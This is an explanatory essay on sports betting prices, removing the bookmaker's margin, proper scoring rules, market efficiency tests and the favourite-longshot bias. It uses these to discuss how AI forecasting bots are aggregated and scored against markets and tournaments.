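# What sports betting market research teaches about aggregating and scoring AI forecasters

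## How betting prices and forecasting contests turn opinions into probabilities

The less a bet pays for a win, the higher the probability its price implies, so a bookmaker's prices for Saturday's football are also a set of forecasts. These forecasts are unusually easy to check because thousands of matches finish every week, on known dates. In *The Wisdom of Crowds in Markets*, a survey for Morgan Stanley, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) liken sports betting to a laboratory for testing whether prices already reflect the available information.

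Forecasting tournaments produce probabilities without betting. An organiser publishes questions, entrants state a probability for each, and the organiser scores the forecasts once the answers are known. Since 2024 many entrants have been AI systems, and some AI systems now also trade in betting markets.

### Four ways of setting a price

A bookmaker is a firm that accepts bets against its own money. With fixed odds, the bettor knows when placing the bet what a win will pay. Decimal odds give the total returned per unit staked, so a winning $100 bet at odds of 1.50 returns $150. American bookmakers write the same price as a "moneyline" of −200, meaning that the bettor risks $200 to win $100. They give an underdog a positive number, so a winning $100 bet at +175 earns a profit of $175. The raw probability is one divided by the decimal odds, or 66.7% for odds of 1.50. It is also the win rate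 at which the bettor would break even.

Bookmakers also sell bets on the size of a victory, using a point spread. A 4-point favourite has to win by more than 4 points for its backers to collect, and if it wins by exactly 4 the bookmaker returns the stakes. Each side is close to an even bet, so most of the forecast is in the spread and little is in the odds. Bettors on either side usually risk $110 to win $100. In Game 5 of the 2026 National Basketball Association (NBA) finals, the San Antonio Spurs were 5.5-point favourites over the New York Knicks. A bookmaker who took $110 on each team would have collected $220, paid $210 to the winning bettor and kept $10, about 4.5% of the money staked.

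Bettors influence these prices only indirectly, since the bookmaker chooses them. Bookmakers can balance the money on the two sides and collect the fee, but Mauboussin and Callahan cite the economist Steven Levitt, who found in 2004 that bookmakers also set spreads to exploit bettors' biases. Mauboussin and Callahan report that some bookmakers now learn from proven winners by letting them bet small amounts early.

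In a pari-mutuel pool, the system at most racetracks, the stakes alone set the price. All the money goes into one pot, the operator removes a commission (the takeout), and the winners share the rest in proportion to their stakes. Mauboussin and Callahan give the example of a $10,000 pool with $4,000 on horse A, which implies a 40% chance of winning. A takeout of 20% leaves $8,000, so a winning $2 ticket on A returns $4 instead of $5. A bettor who agrees that A has a 40% chance therefore expects to get back $1.60 for every $2, and A would need a 50% chance for the bet to break even. The odds keep moving until betting closes, and every ticket pays at the final odds. At one track with both a pool and bookmakers, the bookmakers' prices were fairly efficient from the start, while the pool's prices were less informative early on and improved as money arrived.

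On a betting exchange such as Betfair, customers bet against each other instead of against a bookmaker. One customer backs a team to win, another "lays" it by betting that it won't, and the exchange matches them for a commission. A customer who lays $100 at odds of 2.50 pays the backer $150 if the team wins and keeps the backer's $100 stake if it doesn't.

Event contracts are the same kind of bet in the form of a security. The contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70%. The two best-known platforms are Kalshi, a federally licensed American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. Traders, not the companies, set the prices. Polymarket's *How are prices calculated* explains that a new market begins with no shares. When one trader offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, the platform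 takes the combined dollar and issues one share of each. Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?* describes the same pairing.

Unmatched offers wait in an order book. The trader who posts an offer is the maker, and the trader who accepts it is the taker. When there are too few traders to fill a book, an operator can install an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. In Polymarket's example of its own order book, the best bid for Yes is 34 cents and the best ask is 40 cents. The site displays the midpoint, 37%, but a taker can't trade at 37 cents. Buying Yes costs 40 cents, and buying No costs 66 cents because it amounts to selling Yes at 34. Buying both therefore costs $1.06 and is certain to pay $1. When the gap between bid and ask exceeds 10 cents, the site instead displays the last traded price, which may be out of date. Anyone who compares an AI forecaster with "the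 market price" therefore has to choose among the bid, the ask, the midpoint and the last traded price.

Fees slightly further distort the probabilities implied by prices. Whelan (2023), in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, started from a model in which the price equals the true probability when trading is free, and found that a fee on winnings generally pushes the prices of unlikely events below their true probability. Even at these lower prices, buyers of unlikely contracts lose a larger share of their money after the fee than buyers of likely ones.

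Trading on these platforms is now largely sports betting by volume, though it goes by a different legal name. Mauboussin and Callahan give estimates of sports' share of trading between July 2024 and April 2026, with 80% for Kalshi and about 40% for Polymarket. Asterisk (2026) puts Kalshi's share at roughly 90%.

### Removing the margin

A bookmaker might offer decimal odds of 1.80 on a home win, 3.60 on a draw and 4.50 on an away win in a football match. Dividing 1 by each of the odds gives raw probabilities that add up to 105.6%. They should add up to 100%, because exactly one of these results will happen. The excess is the bookmaker's margin, also called the vig or overround. The usual correction is to divide each raw probability by their sum.

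| Result | Decimal odds | Raw probability | Divided by the sum | Power method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1.80 | 55.6% | 52.6% | 53.7% |
| Draw | 3.60 | 27.8% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Away win | 4.50 | 22.2% | 21.1% | 20.4% |
| Sum | | 105.6% | 100% | 100% |

A bettor who split a stake across all three results in proportion to their raw probabilities would lose 5.3% of it whichever result occurred, since 1 − 1/1.056 is 0.053. The racetrack's 20% takeout is equivalent to a bookmaker's margin of 25%.

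Dividing by the sum assumes that bettors lose the same fraction, on average, on every outcome. But in many betting markets, prices are too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. Several methods try to correct for it. The power method, shown in the last column, raises every raw probability to the same exponent, chosen so that the results sum to 100%. Shin's method treats the margin as the bookmaker's protection against bettors with inside information and uses the odds to estimate how many there are.

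The choice of method hardly matters for that football match, but it matters more for a tennis match with odds of 1.10 and 8.00. The outsider's raw probability is 12.5%, which division reduces to 12.1% and the power method to 10.0%, a difference of about a fifth.

Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, tested the methods on 90,014 football matches from the 2012 to 2024 seasons, with odds from five bookmakers. Division gave the least accurate probabilities at all five. The best alternative improved on it by at most 0.0013, on a logarithmic score (explained below) of about 1.005, so the gain across all matches is real but very small. The exponent they fitted to past results, where 1 means no favourite-longshot bias, was between 1.06 and 1.15 depending on the bookmaker. For draws, however, plain division was close to the true number at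 all five bookmakers, while at Bet365 every method that corrects for the bias implied significantly fewer draws than occurred.

Plain division is still common. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) applies it to one bookmaker's prices for the 2023 NBA title and cites research that found the resulting probabilities accurate and unbiased. The bookmaker listed the Boston Celtics at +390, a raw 20.4%, and six teams at +50000, a raw 0.2%. The football evidence gives some reason to distrust the figures for those six teams.

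### Scoring a stated probability

Bettors with bad opinions lose money, but forecasters who only state a probability need some other penalty. A scoring rule provides one by calculating a score from the stated probability and the outcome. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% always scores 0.25.

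Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and reports *r*. The Brier score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*²
= (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster controls only *r*, which appears only in the squared term, and that term falls to its minimum of zero when *r* equals *q*. The other term depends on how uncertain the event is, not on the report. A forecaster who believes 70% has an expected score of 0.21 when reporting 70% and 0.30 when rounding up to 100%. A scoring rule is proper if the honest report has the best expected score. Cleaning the Glass' *Predict Scoring FAQ* explains to entrants in a sports prediction contest that answering 100% on a batch of 70% questions gains nothing over answering 70%.

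Even an obvious scoring rule can reward forecasters for exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide for users of a website that hosts forecasting tournaments, gives the example of scoring each forecaster by the probability they gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on 6, a forecaster who truthfully answers 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who answers 5% scores 0.80.

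Metaculus instead bases its scores on the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, which is also proper. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0, though Goto and colleagues, like many statisticians, flip the sign so that lower is better. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score at the extremes. A wrong forecast of 99% scores −4.6 and a wrong forecast of 99.9% scores −6.9, but when the forecast is right, the extra confidence improves the score by only 0.009. The Brier scores of the two wrong forecasts would be almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. A wrong forecast of 100% would have a logarithmic score of minus infinity, so Metaculus limits answers on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

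Two rescaled versions of the logarithmic score appear throughout the evidence on AI forecasters. The baseline score gives 0 to a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question and 100 to a perfect forecast. The peer score is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question. If three people give 80%, 60% and 50% to an event that then happens, their peer scores are +37.9, −5.3 and −32.6. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero, so a good score means only that a forecaster did better than the others on that question. A "spot" version counts only the forecast in place at one set time.

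### Tournaments and the bots that enter them

A tournament is a batch of such questions with a leaderboard and usually a prize pool. Metaculus ranks entrants by the sum of their peer scores, which favours those who answer many questions. It also combines everyone's answers into a community forecast, a median that gives recent answers more weight. This forecast beats most of its contributors, so copying it would earn a decent score. To prevent that, Metaculus hides it during the opening period of many tournament questions.

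Metaculus opened its first contest for forecasting bots in July 2024. *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* described four quarterly contests of $30,000 each, closed to human entrants, with five to ten yes-or-no questions a day that each stayed open for 24 hours. According to Metaculus (2026), the current version has three seasons a year, each with $50,000 in prizes and 300 to 500 questions, and a fortnightly contest of about 60 questions that software writes and resolves. A developer may enter one bot for prizes, no human may intervene in its forecasts, and the bot must post its reasoning with each one. Metaculus reports that 173 bots answered 297 scored questions in the spring 2026 season, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional human forecasters answered 99 of the same questions for comparison. By the summer season the number of bots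 had grown to 274, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference between the best ten and the professionals.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes an AI forecaster as a leading language model plus a "scaffold", a program that takes the model through a long research process. Some scaffolds are simple. Metaculus runs its own bots on a single prompt that supplies the question and a news summary, then asks the model to note how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario each for No and Yes before giving a probability. Other scaffolds are more elaborate, and a single leaderboard entry can already be an aggregate. Metaculus reports that the spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several research tools in parallel and combines the results of multiple runs. The highest-placed open-source bot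 took the median of forecasts from several companies' models.

Metaculus separates human and machine entrants less strictly elsewhere on the site. Bots may enter the Metaculus Cup, its most popular contest for people, but cannot win prizes. The competition rules also let human entrants use AI tools as long as the final forecasts reflect their own decisions.

AI systems also forecast outside tournaments. Benchmarks set every system the same questions and publish a ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* discusses one such benchmark, which compares AI systems with people who have a record of exceptional accuracy. Other systems trade in prediction markets. The company FutureSearch put AI forecasters into a play-money market in January 2024, and its founder writes in Asterisk that they outperformed most of the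 human traders. One founder told Alexander that a system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Unlike a tournament bot, a trading system has to decide how much to stake as well as estimate a probability.

Betting markets and forecasting tournaments both combine opinions into a forecast and provide a way to rank the participants. In a market, trading combines the opinions of everyone who bets into one price, and bettors can be ranked by their profits and losses. A tournament combines its entrants' answers into a median and ranks them by score. Betting has a far longer record. People were already quoting odds on the choice of a pope in 1503, and Joseph Oller introduced the pari-mutuel pool in France in 1867, while organised contests between forecasting bots date from 2024. Researchers have used the betting record to study how biased, well-informed and dishonest participants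 affect a forecast, but it is unclear how much of what they found holds when the participants are AI systems.

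## What it means for a betting market to be efficient

A betting market is efficient if its price already reflects the available information, so that no rule based on that information beats it. Researchers have used the word for three different claims. The first is that prices are calibrated, so that outcomes with an implied probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. The second is that no betting rule makes money after the bookmaker's margin. The third and most demanding is that no other forecast contains useful information that the price lacks. A market can meet one of these standards and fail another, and an AI forecaster is worth consulting alongside a market only if the market fails the third.

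### Are the prices calibrated?

The simplest test groups past prices and compares each group's average price with how often the outcomes happened. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) formed the groups by rounding every forecast to the nearest 5%. If five teams each had a forecast of about 40% and three won, the observed rate is 60%, 20 points above the forecast.

A forecast can be well calibrated and still useless. It rains in New York on about 121 days a year, so a forecaster who says 33% every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. Goel and colleagues found something similar in American football's National Football League (NFL). Giving the home team a 58% chance in every game produced a calibration error of 0.02, the same as the Las Vegas betting market's. The two forecasts differed in what Goel and colleagues call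 discrimination, which measures how much the observed win rate varies from one group of forecasts to the next. It was 0.17 for Las Vegas and zero for the constant 58%.

A regression can test calibration without grouping. In *Comparing Two Methods for Testing the Efficiency of Sports Betting Markets*, Hegarty and Whelan (2024) took the average closing odds for 84,230 European football matches and 55,988 tennis matches, and divided the inverse odds by their sum to get implied probabilities without the bookmaker's margin. They then regressed the error in each price (the outcome, 0 or 1, minus the implied probability) on the implied probability. Calibrated prices would give a slope of zero. The slopes were 0.075 for football and 0.066 for tennis, both far too large to be chance. The fitted line for football implies that outcomes priced at 10% happen about 8% of the time, and outcomes priced at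 80% about 83.5% of the time. Both markets have a favourite-longshot bias and so fail the calibration test.

### Does any rule make a profit?

The same markets pass the profit test easily. Hegarty and Whelan used their regression to predict the return on each of the 252,690 possible football bets. Only 343 had a predicted return above the stake, and only 14 of those were clearly above it once they allowed for statistical error. Bets on favourites lost less than bets on outsiders, but even the 1% of football bets with the shortest odds returned an average of 99.7 cents per dollar staked.

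The margin explains how both results can hold. Suppose a bookmaker offers decimal odds of 1.90 on each of two teams. The raw probabilities are 52.6% each, the margin is 5.3%, and the implied probability is 50%. If one team's true chance is 52%, a bettor who knows this and stakes $100 on that team will get back $98.80 on average. Bettors therefore have no reason to correct the price, and a researcher who looks for profitable rules will find none. The market looks efficient by this test whenever the team's true chance is between 47.4% and 52.6%. At a racetrack with a 20% takeout, a horse with an implied probability of 40% could have a true chance of nearly 50%, and a bettor who knew this still couldn't profit by backing it.

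Small pricing errors are also hard to detect. If a type of team wins 52% of its games when the market prices it at 50%, a researcher needs about 2,400 games for the difference to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance.

A market may be "weakly" efficient in one author's sense and not in another's. Hegarty and Whelan follow an older convention in which a market is weakly efficient if no bet has a positive expected return, and "strongly" efficient if all bets on the same event have the same expected return. In finance, "weak-form" efficiency usually means that past prices do not help predict future ones.

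### Does another forecast add information?

This test puts the price and a rival forecast into one regression. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has 1.10 and 25% has −1.10. The researcher then fits

log-odds(event) = *a* + *b* × log-odds(price) + *c* × log-odds(rival)

to a set of past questions. If the price already contains everything in the rival forecast, *a* is 0, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0. A positive *c* means that the rival forecast holds information that the price lacks. Leaving out the last term turns the regression into another test of calibration.

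Suppose the price of an event is 60%, an AI forecaster says 75%, and past questions have given *a* = 0, *b* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1. The combined forecast is 61.7%. With a margin of 5.3%, a bettor would need a 63.2% chance to break even, so the forecaster adds information, but not enough to make the bet profitable. The test can therefore detect mispricing that the profit test misses. With *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.3, the combined forecast would be 65.8% and the bet would be profitable.

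A rival forecaster with a worse Brier score than the market price can still have a positive *c* if its forecasts contain information missing from the price. But the researcher has to record both forecasts at the same moment, because a rival forecast made a day later may look informative only because it is newer. The researcher also needs many questions. If an AI system reads the market price before answering, its forecasts will be close to the price, and the two will differ too little for the regression to estimate *c* precisely.

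Betting researchers usually run this test on two prices for the same game. Miller and Rapach (2013), in *An intra-week efficiency analysis of bookie-quoted NFL betting lines in NYC*, studied three successive point spreads for each game. One person set the first, eight to ten bettors shaped the second, and the wider public shaped the last. The spreads became more informative over the week. Goel and colleagues instead added the identities of the two teams to the NFL point spread to see whether the market consistently misjudged any team. The typical error in predicting the final margin of victory was 13.3 points with or without the team identities.

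### The search for profitable rules

*Efficient Spread Betting Markets* (Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert, 2022) collects 628 tests from 46 papers of simple betting rules, such as always betting on the home team or against last week's big winners. All the tests concern point spreads, where either side of a bet should win about half the time. At the usual American terms of risking $110 to win $100, a bettor has to win 52.4% of the time to break even. The paper therefore compares each rule's win rate with both 50% and 52.4%.

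More than half of the rules would have made money in the data they were originally tested on. Only 7% made a statistically significant profit, which is not much more than luck would produce, since about 5% of break-even rules would pass the same test. Journals also prefer to publish rules that work. Vandenbruaene and colleagues therefore raised the significance threshold from the usual 1.96 standard errors to 3. No rule was significantly profitable by that standard, although 3% still had win rates significantly different from 50%.

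Some of the best-known betting rules also stopped working. Betting on home underdogs in the NFL was significantly profitable between 1973 and 1987, but more recently these bets have won less than half the time. One pair of researchers found that home underdogs in playoff games beat the spread more than 70% of the time, but a later paper with more games found no effect.

Requiring 3 standard errors would reject modest real profits along with lucky ones. A bettor who truly wins 54% of spread bets earns about 3% on the money staked, but would need roughly 8,600 bets to reach that threshold, which is more than thirty NFL seasons of betting on every game. Better evidence against profitable rules is that win rates in the survey get closer to 50% as the samples get larger, as we would expect if the profits came from luck rather than a lasting edge. *Are Betting Markets Inefficient?* (Winkelmann,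 Ötting and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to show that small samples can hide real inefficiency, and that a fully efficient market will sometimes look inefficient for a while.

In *Beating the House*, Ramesh, Mostofa and colleagues (2019) claim to have found betting rules that work in five American leagues. They collected point spreads from up to 16 Las Vegas sportsbooks, looked up how often teams with those spreads had won in the past, and bet on a team to win whenever the best available moneyline paid more than that record justified. The simplest version of the rule returned 10.8% on 742 NFL bets and 3.4% on 2,386 NBA bets, but lost money on college football and college basketball.

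They then added two thresholds for deciding which bets to take, and chose the values that made the most money in the same data. Returns rose to between 4% and 17%. They resampled the games 10,000 times to check that this was not luck, and the best thresholds gave a profit every time. But they chose new thresholds for each resample, which makes a profit likely even for a worthless rule. A proper check would have fixed the thresholds on early seasons and tested them on later ones.

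There is still some evidence that individual sportsbooks post prices out of line with the rest. Random moneyline bets in the same data roughly broke even in four of the five leagues, as one would expect if taking the best price at each game had already removed most of the margin. Random spread bets lost 4.4%. Hegarty and Whelan warn that bookmakers often offer the best odds to attract new customers, limit the stakes at those odds, and cut off people who regularly take them. The results of such bets are weak evidence of whether the consensus price is a good forecast.

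### Baseball prices that got worse

Simon (2024), in *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook*, followed the prices of 3,681 Major League Baseball games at four sportsbooks from opening to closing, which allows all three tests on the same games. The prices roughly passed the calibration test, but simple betting strategies would have made a significant profit, and price movements were partly predictable.

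Prices tended to overreact. If a team's implied probability rose from 55% to 58%, part of that rise would reverse on average, so a bettor who had watched the price move had information that the current price did not reflect. Vandenbruaene and colleagues report a similar pattern in point spreads, where home teams that became bigger favourites before the game beat the spread less often. In most of those studies the effect was too weak to meet the stricter standard.

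The price at the start of a weekend day game was also significantly worse than the price 90 minutes earlier, possibly because of a late rush of casual bettors. This decline is a problem for anyone who treats the closing line as the best available forecast or scores an AI forecaster against the last price before an event.

Whether the profits would last is less certain. Paul and Weinbach (2008), in *Line Movements and Market Timing in the Baseball Gambling Market*, also found profitable rules based on baseball price movements at a Las Vegas sportsbook in the 2003 season, but an offshore sportsbook's 2006 prices appeared efficient. Simon's finding about overreaction does not depend on the profits, since a price can move predictably by less than the sportsbook's margin.

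### How much is there to know?

A price may use all the available information and still predict poorly if that information is poor. Goel and colleagues compared markets with very simple forecasts. Their formula for an NFL game starts at 58% for the home team and adds half the difference between the home team's and the visitors' win rates over their last 16 games. If the home team has won 12 of 16 and the visitors 6 of 16, the formula gives 77%. It ignores injuries, weather and other information that bettors study.

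The table shows the typical error, in points, in predicting the final margin of victory. A game is uneven if one team had won at least 9 of its last 16 games and the other had lost at least 9 of its last 16.

| Forecast | All games | Uneven games |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas market | 13.3 | 13.2 |
| TradeSports, a betting exchange | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Average entry in an online contest | 13.4 | 13.4 |
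| Win-rate formula | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| Home advantage only | 14.5 | 15.1 |

The market beat the formula by 3%. Over 19,633 baseball games, the market and a similar formula were equally accurate to two decimal places. A play-money market called the Hollywood Stock Exchange predicted the opening-weekend revenue of 97 films, and it beat a model that used only the number of screens and the volume of web searches by only 6%. Goel and colleagues concluded that two or three facts supply nearly all the predictive power.

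Daniel Reeves, a co-author of the paper, takes this as a sign that human forecasters may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, in which case AI systems will level off at about the human level. Scott Alexander disagrees in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He points out that knowing the two teams' records improved the football forecast by 0.8 points on the scoreboard (he mistakenly calls them percentage points), and that the market improved it by another 0.4, half as much as the records did.

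His main argument is that sports are designed to be hard to predict. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams even, because fewer people would watch if the winner were obvious. In the NFL data, using the market price gave a Brier score about 0.04 better than answering 50% every time. On Metaculus, whose questions are mostly about world events, professional forecasters scored 0.13 better than answering 50%.

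Newer data support the claim that predictability depends on the subject. *Predictability in Major League Sports* (2026) gives Brier scores for betting prices in the 2009 to 2025 seasons. The prices improved on a constant 50% forecast by 0.011 in baseball, 0.014 in ice hockey, 0.047 in the NFL and 0.051 in the NBA. The NBA figure is almost five times the baseball figure but still well below 0.13, so the sports results don't set a ceiling for other subjects.

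But a larger improvement over always answering 50% does not show that there is more room for skill. Half the questions in a tournament might be near-certainties, at 99% or 1%, and the other half coin tosses. With very little expertise, a forecaster could recognise the near-certainties, answer 50% to the rest, and get an average Brier score of 0.13, which is 0.12 better than always answering 50%. Alexander's comparison would bear on the 2010 finding only if it included a simple model for the Metaculus questions, such as one based on how often similar events have happened before. He partly concedes this, writing that most of the accuracy on a question about American bombing would come from knowing whether the country was Iran or Canada.

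The 2010 paper has a similar weakness. Goel and colleagues anticipated the objection about close contests, so they tested uneven games separately. But a team with nine wins in 16 is barely above average, and 37% of all games met their definition of uneven, so the test is weak evidence about questions where the right answer is 1% or 99%. They also cited research in which opinion polls, corrected for their tendency to overstate the current leader's chances, forecast elections better than the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange. If so, the polls contained information that the market's prices lacked. It is still unclear how far markets or AI systems beat simple rules at forecasting world events.

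Alexander estimates that the possible gain is moderate. He calculates that if AI systems improved on the best human forecasters by as much as the 2010 markets improved on simple models, they would give an average probability of 54% to events that the market put at 50% and that went on to happen. He reached this figure through a chain of rough conversions between scores, so it is little more than a guess.

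### Small markets, distant dates and disputed results

Vandenbruaene and colleagues explain that sports are convenient for testing efficiency because bets settle within days, traders do not affect the result, and the outcomes of different games are independent. Many questions that people ask AI forecasters lack some of these features.

Small markets have wider gaps between the prices at which traders will buy and sell. With the 34-cent bid and 40-cent ask in Polymarket's example, a taker can't expect to profit if the true probability is between 34% and 40%, so the gap acts like a bookmaker's margin. A small market may also have too few traders to supply the information, and Goel and colleagues cite research in which repeated polling was more robust than a market with few participants. Beyond a certain size, though, more money seems to add little accuracy. Legal sports betting in the United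 States grew from $6.6 billion in 2018 to more than $165 billion in 2025, but *Predictability in Major League Sports* reports that prices in recent seasons were about as accurate as oddsmakers' predictions in the 1980s and 1990s.

Long horizons distort prices even when every trader agrees on the probability. Suppose an event has a 95% chance, the contract settles in five years, and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. If the platform pays no interest, a buyer of Yes should pay at most 78 cents, the value today of 95 cents in five years. A buyer of No should pay at most 4 cents, which corresponds to a Yes price of 96 cents. Neither purchase is attractive at Yes prices between 78 and 96 cents, so the price can stay at 80 cents even though everyone thinks the event is 95% likely. An AI forecaster that says 95% would then appear to add information, although the gap is due only to the interest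 rate. It also takes years to collect a sample of long-dated questions, and many can depend on the same election or war, so 300 of them may provide much less evidence than 300 football matches.

When a result can be disputed, the market price is a forecast of the platform's ruling rather than of the event, because the ruling determines which traders are paid. If an event is 98% likely and there is a 5% chance that the platform will rule the wrong way, the correct price is about 93%. Scoring AI systems against the ruling will therefore favour one that answers 93%, while scoring them against an independent check of the event will favour one that answers 98%. This problem is rare in football betting because the final score is seldom in doubt.

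## Biased bettors and what they do to prices

Researchers have measured the favourite-longshot bias at racetracks since 1949, and it is why football and tennis prices fail the calibration test. An AI forecaster that uses market prices as an input also absorbs the bias.

### Telling the bias apart from other errors

Suppose a market sells Yes contracts that pay $1, and a researcher groups thousands of them by price and counts how many in each group win. The table gives invented win rates for three kinds of error.

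| Price of Yes | Favourite-longshot bias | Buyer's return under that bias | Optimism for Yes | Noisy prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 8% | −20% | 8% | 13% |
| 30 cents | 29% | −3.3% | 27% | 32% |
| 50 cents | 50% | 0% | 47% | 50% |
| 70 cents | 71% | +1.4% | 67% | 68% |
| 90 cents | 92% | +2.2% | 88% | 87% |

Under the favourite-longshot bias, prices are too close to 50%. Suppose contracts priced at 10 cents win 8% of the time and contracts priced at 90 cents win 92% of the time. Both prices are off by 2 points, but on average the buyer of the cheap contract loses a fifth of the stake, while the buyer of the expensive one gains about 2%.

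If traders simply like to bet that things will happen, Yes contracts cost too much at every price, including 90 cents. Researchers can see this only by looking at Yes contracts separately from No contracts. Suppose Yes contracts win 8% of the time at 10 cents and 88% of the time at 90 cents. The No contracts that match the 90-cent Yes contracts cost 10 cents and win 12% of the time. Pooling equal numbers of Yes and No contracts at 10 cents would give a 10% win rate, and the market would look perfectly calibrated.

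Random errors in prices have the opposite effect to the favourite-longshot bias, making low-priced outcomes look underpriced. If every match is an even contest but a careless bookmaker implies 40% for one team and 60% for the other, the teams at 40% will still win half their matches. Team loyalty creates a different bias, because fans overpay for their own side whatever its chances. This bias shows up only when researchers group prices by team, and Goel and colleagues found no sign of it when they added team identities to the NFL point spread.

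Luck can also produce any of these patterns in a small sample. Greenberg and Solak (2026) report in *2025 NFL betting wrapped* that favourites beat the point spread in 53.3% of games in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025. A season has about 270 games, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so neither figure is strong evidence of a lasting bias.

### Why bettors overpay for outsiders

In *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (2010), Snowberg and Wolfers analysed all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States between 1992 and 2001. Betting on horses at random lost 23% of the money staked, while always betting on the favourite lost 5.5%. Bets on horses at 100 to 1 or longer, where a winning $1 bet earns at least $100, lost about 61%. Australian and British races showed the same pattern, but earlier researchers had found no bias in several thousand races in Hong Kong and Japan.

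One explanation is that bettors enjoy risk and accept a worse average return for the chance of a big win. Another is that they care only about their average return but misjudge small probabilities, treating a 1% chance much like a 2% chance. We cannot tell which is right from bets on the winner alone, because either theory can fit any pattern of odds.

Snowberg and Wolfers therefore turned to bets on more than one horse, such as the exacta, a bet on which horse will finish first and which second. If horse A is at 4 to 1 and horse B is at 9 to 1, bettors who judge one step at a time treat A's chance of winning as 1 in 5, or 20%, and B's as 1 in 10, or 10%. They then treat B's chance of finishing second if A wins as 10% divided by the remaining 80%, or 12.5%. Multiplying 20% by 12.5% gives 2.5%, which corresponds to odds of 39 to 1. The same steps for B first and A second give 44 to 1.

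Snowberg and Wolfers found these average odds for such pairs. If bettors loved risk, the odds should be shorter, because bettors who accept heavy losses on horses at 39 to 1 should accept similar losses on an exacta at 39 to 1. Across 197,551 exactas, price predictions from the misjudgement theory were off by 28% on average, and those from the risk theory by 34%. For trifectas, which require picking the first three horses in order, the errors were 57% and 100%.

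The result assumes that bettors work through the two steps of a combined bet. If they misjudged the overall 2.5% chance directly, the misjudgement theory would predict the same odds as love of risk. Neither theory explained the prices well at very long odds.

Disagreement can produce the bias even if bettors are right on average, as Ali explained in a 1977 study of more than 20,000 horse races. Suppose the favourite in a two-horse race has a 70% chance of winning, bettors' estimates of that chance are spread evenly between 50% and 90%, and the pari-mutuel pool has no takeout. Each person bets $1 on the horse that looks like better value at the final odds. If the pool implied 70%, only half of the bettors would back the favourite, and their bets would push its implied probability down towards 50%. The favourite's implied probability settles at 64.3%, because 64.3% of bettors think its chance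 is higher than that. The outsider's implied probability is then 35.7%, although its true chance is 30%.

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, modeled Kalshi using the same idea. In their model, traders with the most extreme opinions become takers, who accept existing offers because they would rather pay more than risk missing the trade. They therefore do worse than makers, who post the offers. But makers' purchases also showed the bias, so Bürgi and colleagues had to add to the model a small tendency to overestimate low probabilities.

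*Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities* (Nash, 2018) shows that random error in people's estimates can be enough to raise the price of outsiders. If an outsider has a 30% chance of winning, a seller who accepts $1 bets on it at an implied 20% loses 50 cents per bet on average, but at an implied 40% gains only 25 cents. A seller who makes both errors equally often therefore loses money and will want a higher price for outsiders. Bookmakers may also shorten the odds on outsiders to protect themselves from bettors with inside information, which is what Shin's method of removing the margin assumes.

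Snowberg and Wolfers argue that their exacta result also counts against the theories of Ali and Shin, since those theories also apply to a bet's overall chance of winning. This is reasonable evidence for misjudgement at the racetrack, but it doesn't rule out that disagreement among bettors contributes on an exchange, where the gap between makers and takers is hard to explain without it.

### Bookmakers who bet against their customers

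Bettors make a different mistake against a point spread. The spread gives each side a chance of about 50%, so there are no longshots. Most people still prefer to back the better team, and a bookmaker who knows this can profit.

Levitt (2002, *How Do Markets Function?*, the working paper for his 2004 article) tested whether bookmakers balance the money on the two sides, using 19,770 picks by 285 entrants in an online NFL contest. Entrants paid $250 each and picked five games a week against the spread. In almost half of the games, at least two-thirds of the picks were on one side. Favourites attracted 60.6% of the picks, and favourites playing away attracted 68.2%.

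If bookmakers wanted balanced books, they could have made the favourites' spreads harder to beat until the picks evened out. Levitt argues that they stop short of this on purpose. Suppose bettors risk $110 to win $100, a share *f* of them back the favourite, and the favourite beats the spread with probability *p*. The bookmaker's expected profit per bet is

$110 × *L* − $100 × (1 − *L*), where *L* = *f*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *f*)*p*

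is the share of bets that lose. If either *f* or *p* is 50%, then *L* is 50% and the profit is $5. If 63% of bettors back the favourite and the bookmaker sets the spread so that favourites beat it only 48% of the time, *L* rises to 50.5% and the profit to $6.09. People who bet on the underdog win 52% of the time, which is still below the 52.4% they need to break even. Over a season of about 250 games, the bookmaker would lose money less than once in a hundred years.

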